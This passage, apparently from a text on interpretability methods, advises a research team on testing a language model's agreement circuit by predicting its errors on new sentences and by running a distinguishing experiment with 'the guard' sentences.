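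On the practical view, the team can claim little so far, because recovering a logit difference is not itself a practical use. If the purpose is to predict which sentences the model will get wrong, the team should make predictions for new sentences using the favoured circuit, the shortcut and random circuits of the same size, then compare them with the model's actual errors. If the shortcut predicts the errors as well as the favoured circuit does, it is the better tool for this purpose because it is simpler, even though it scored 20 points lower in the original comparison.

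If the team can run only one more experiment, it should probably test the sentences about the guard. They are easy to write, and they distinguish the favoured explanation from a specific rival that the original prompts could not test. If the model continues with "is", that is strong evidence against the subject account. The preposition rule fails if the model continues with "are", unless the model handles these sentences by a different mechanism. The team can check for that by running its circuit alone on the new sentences.
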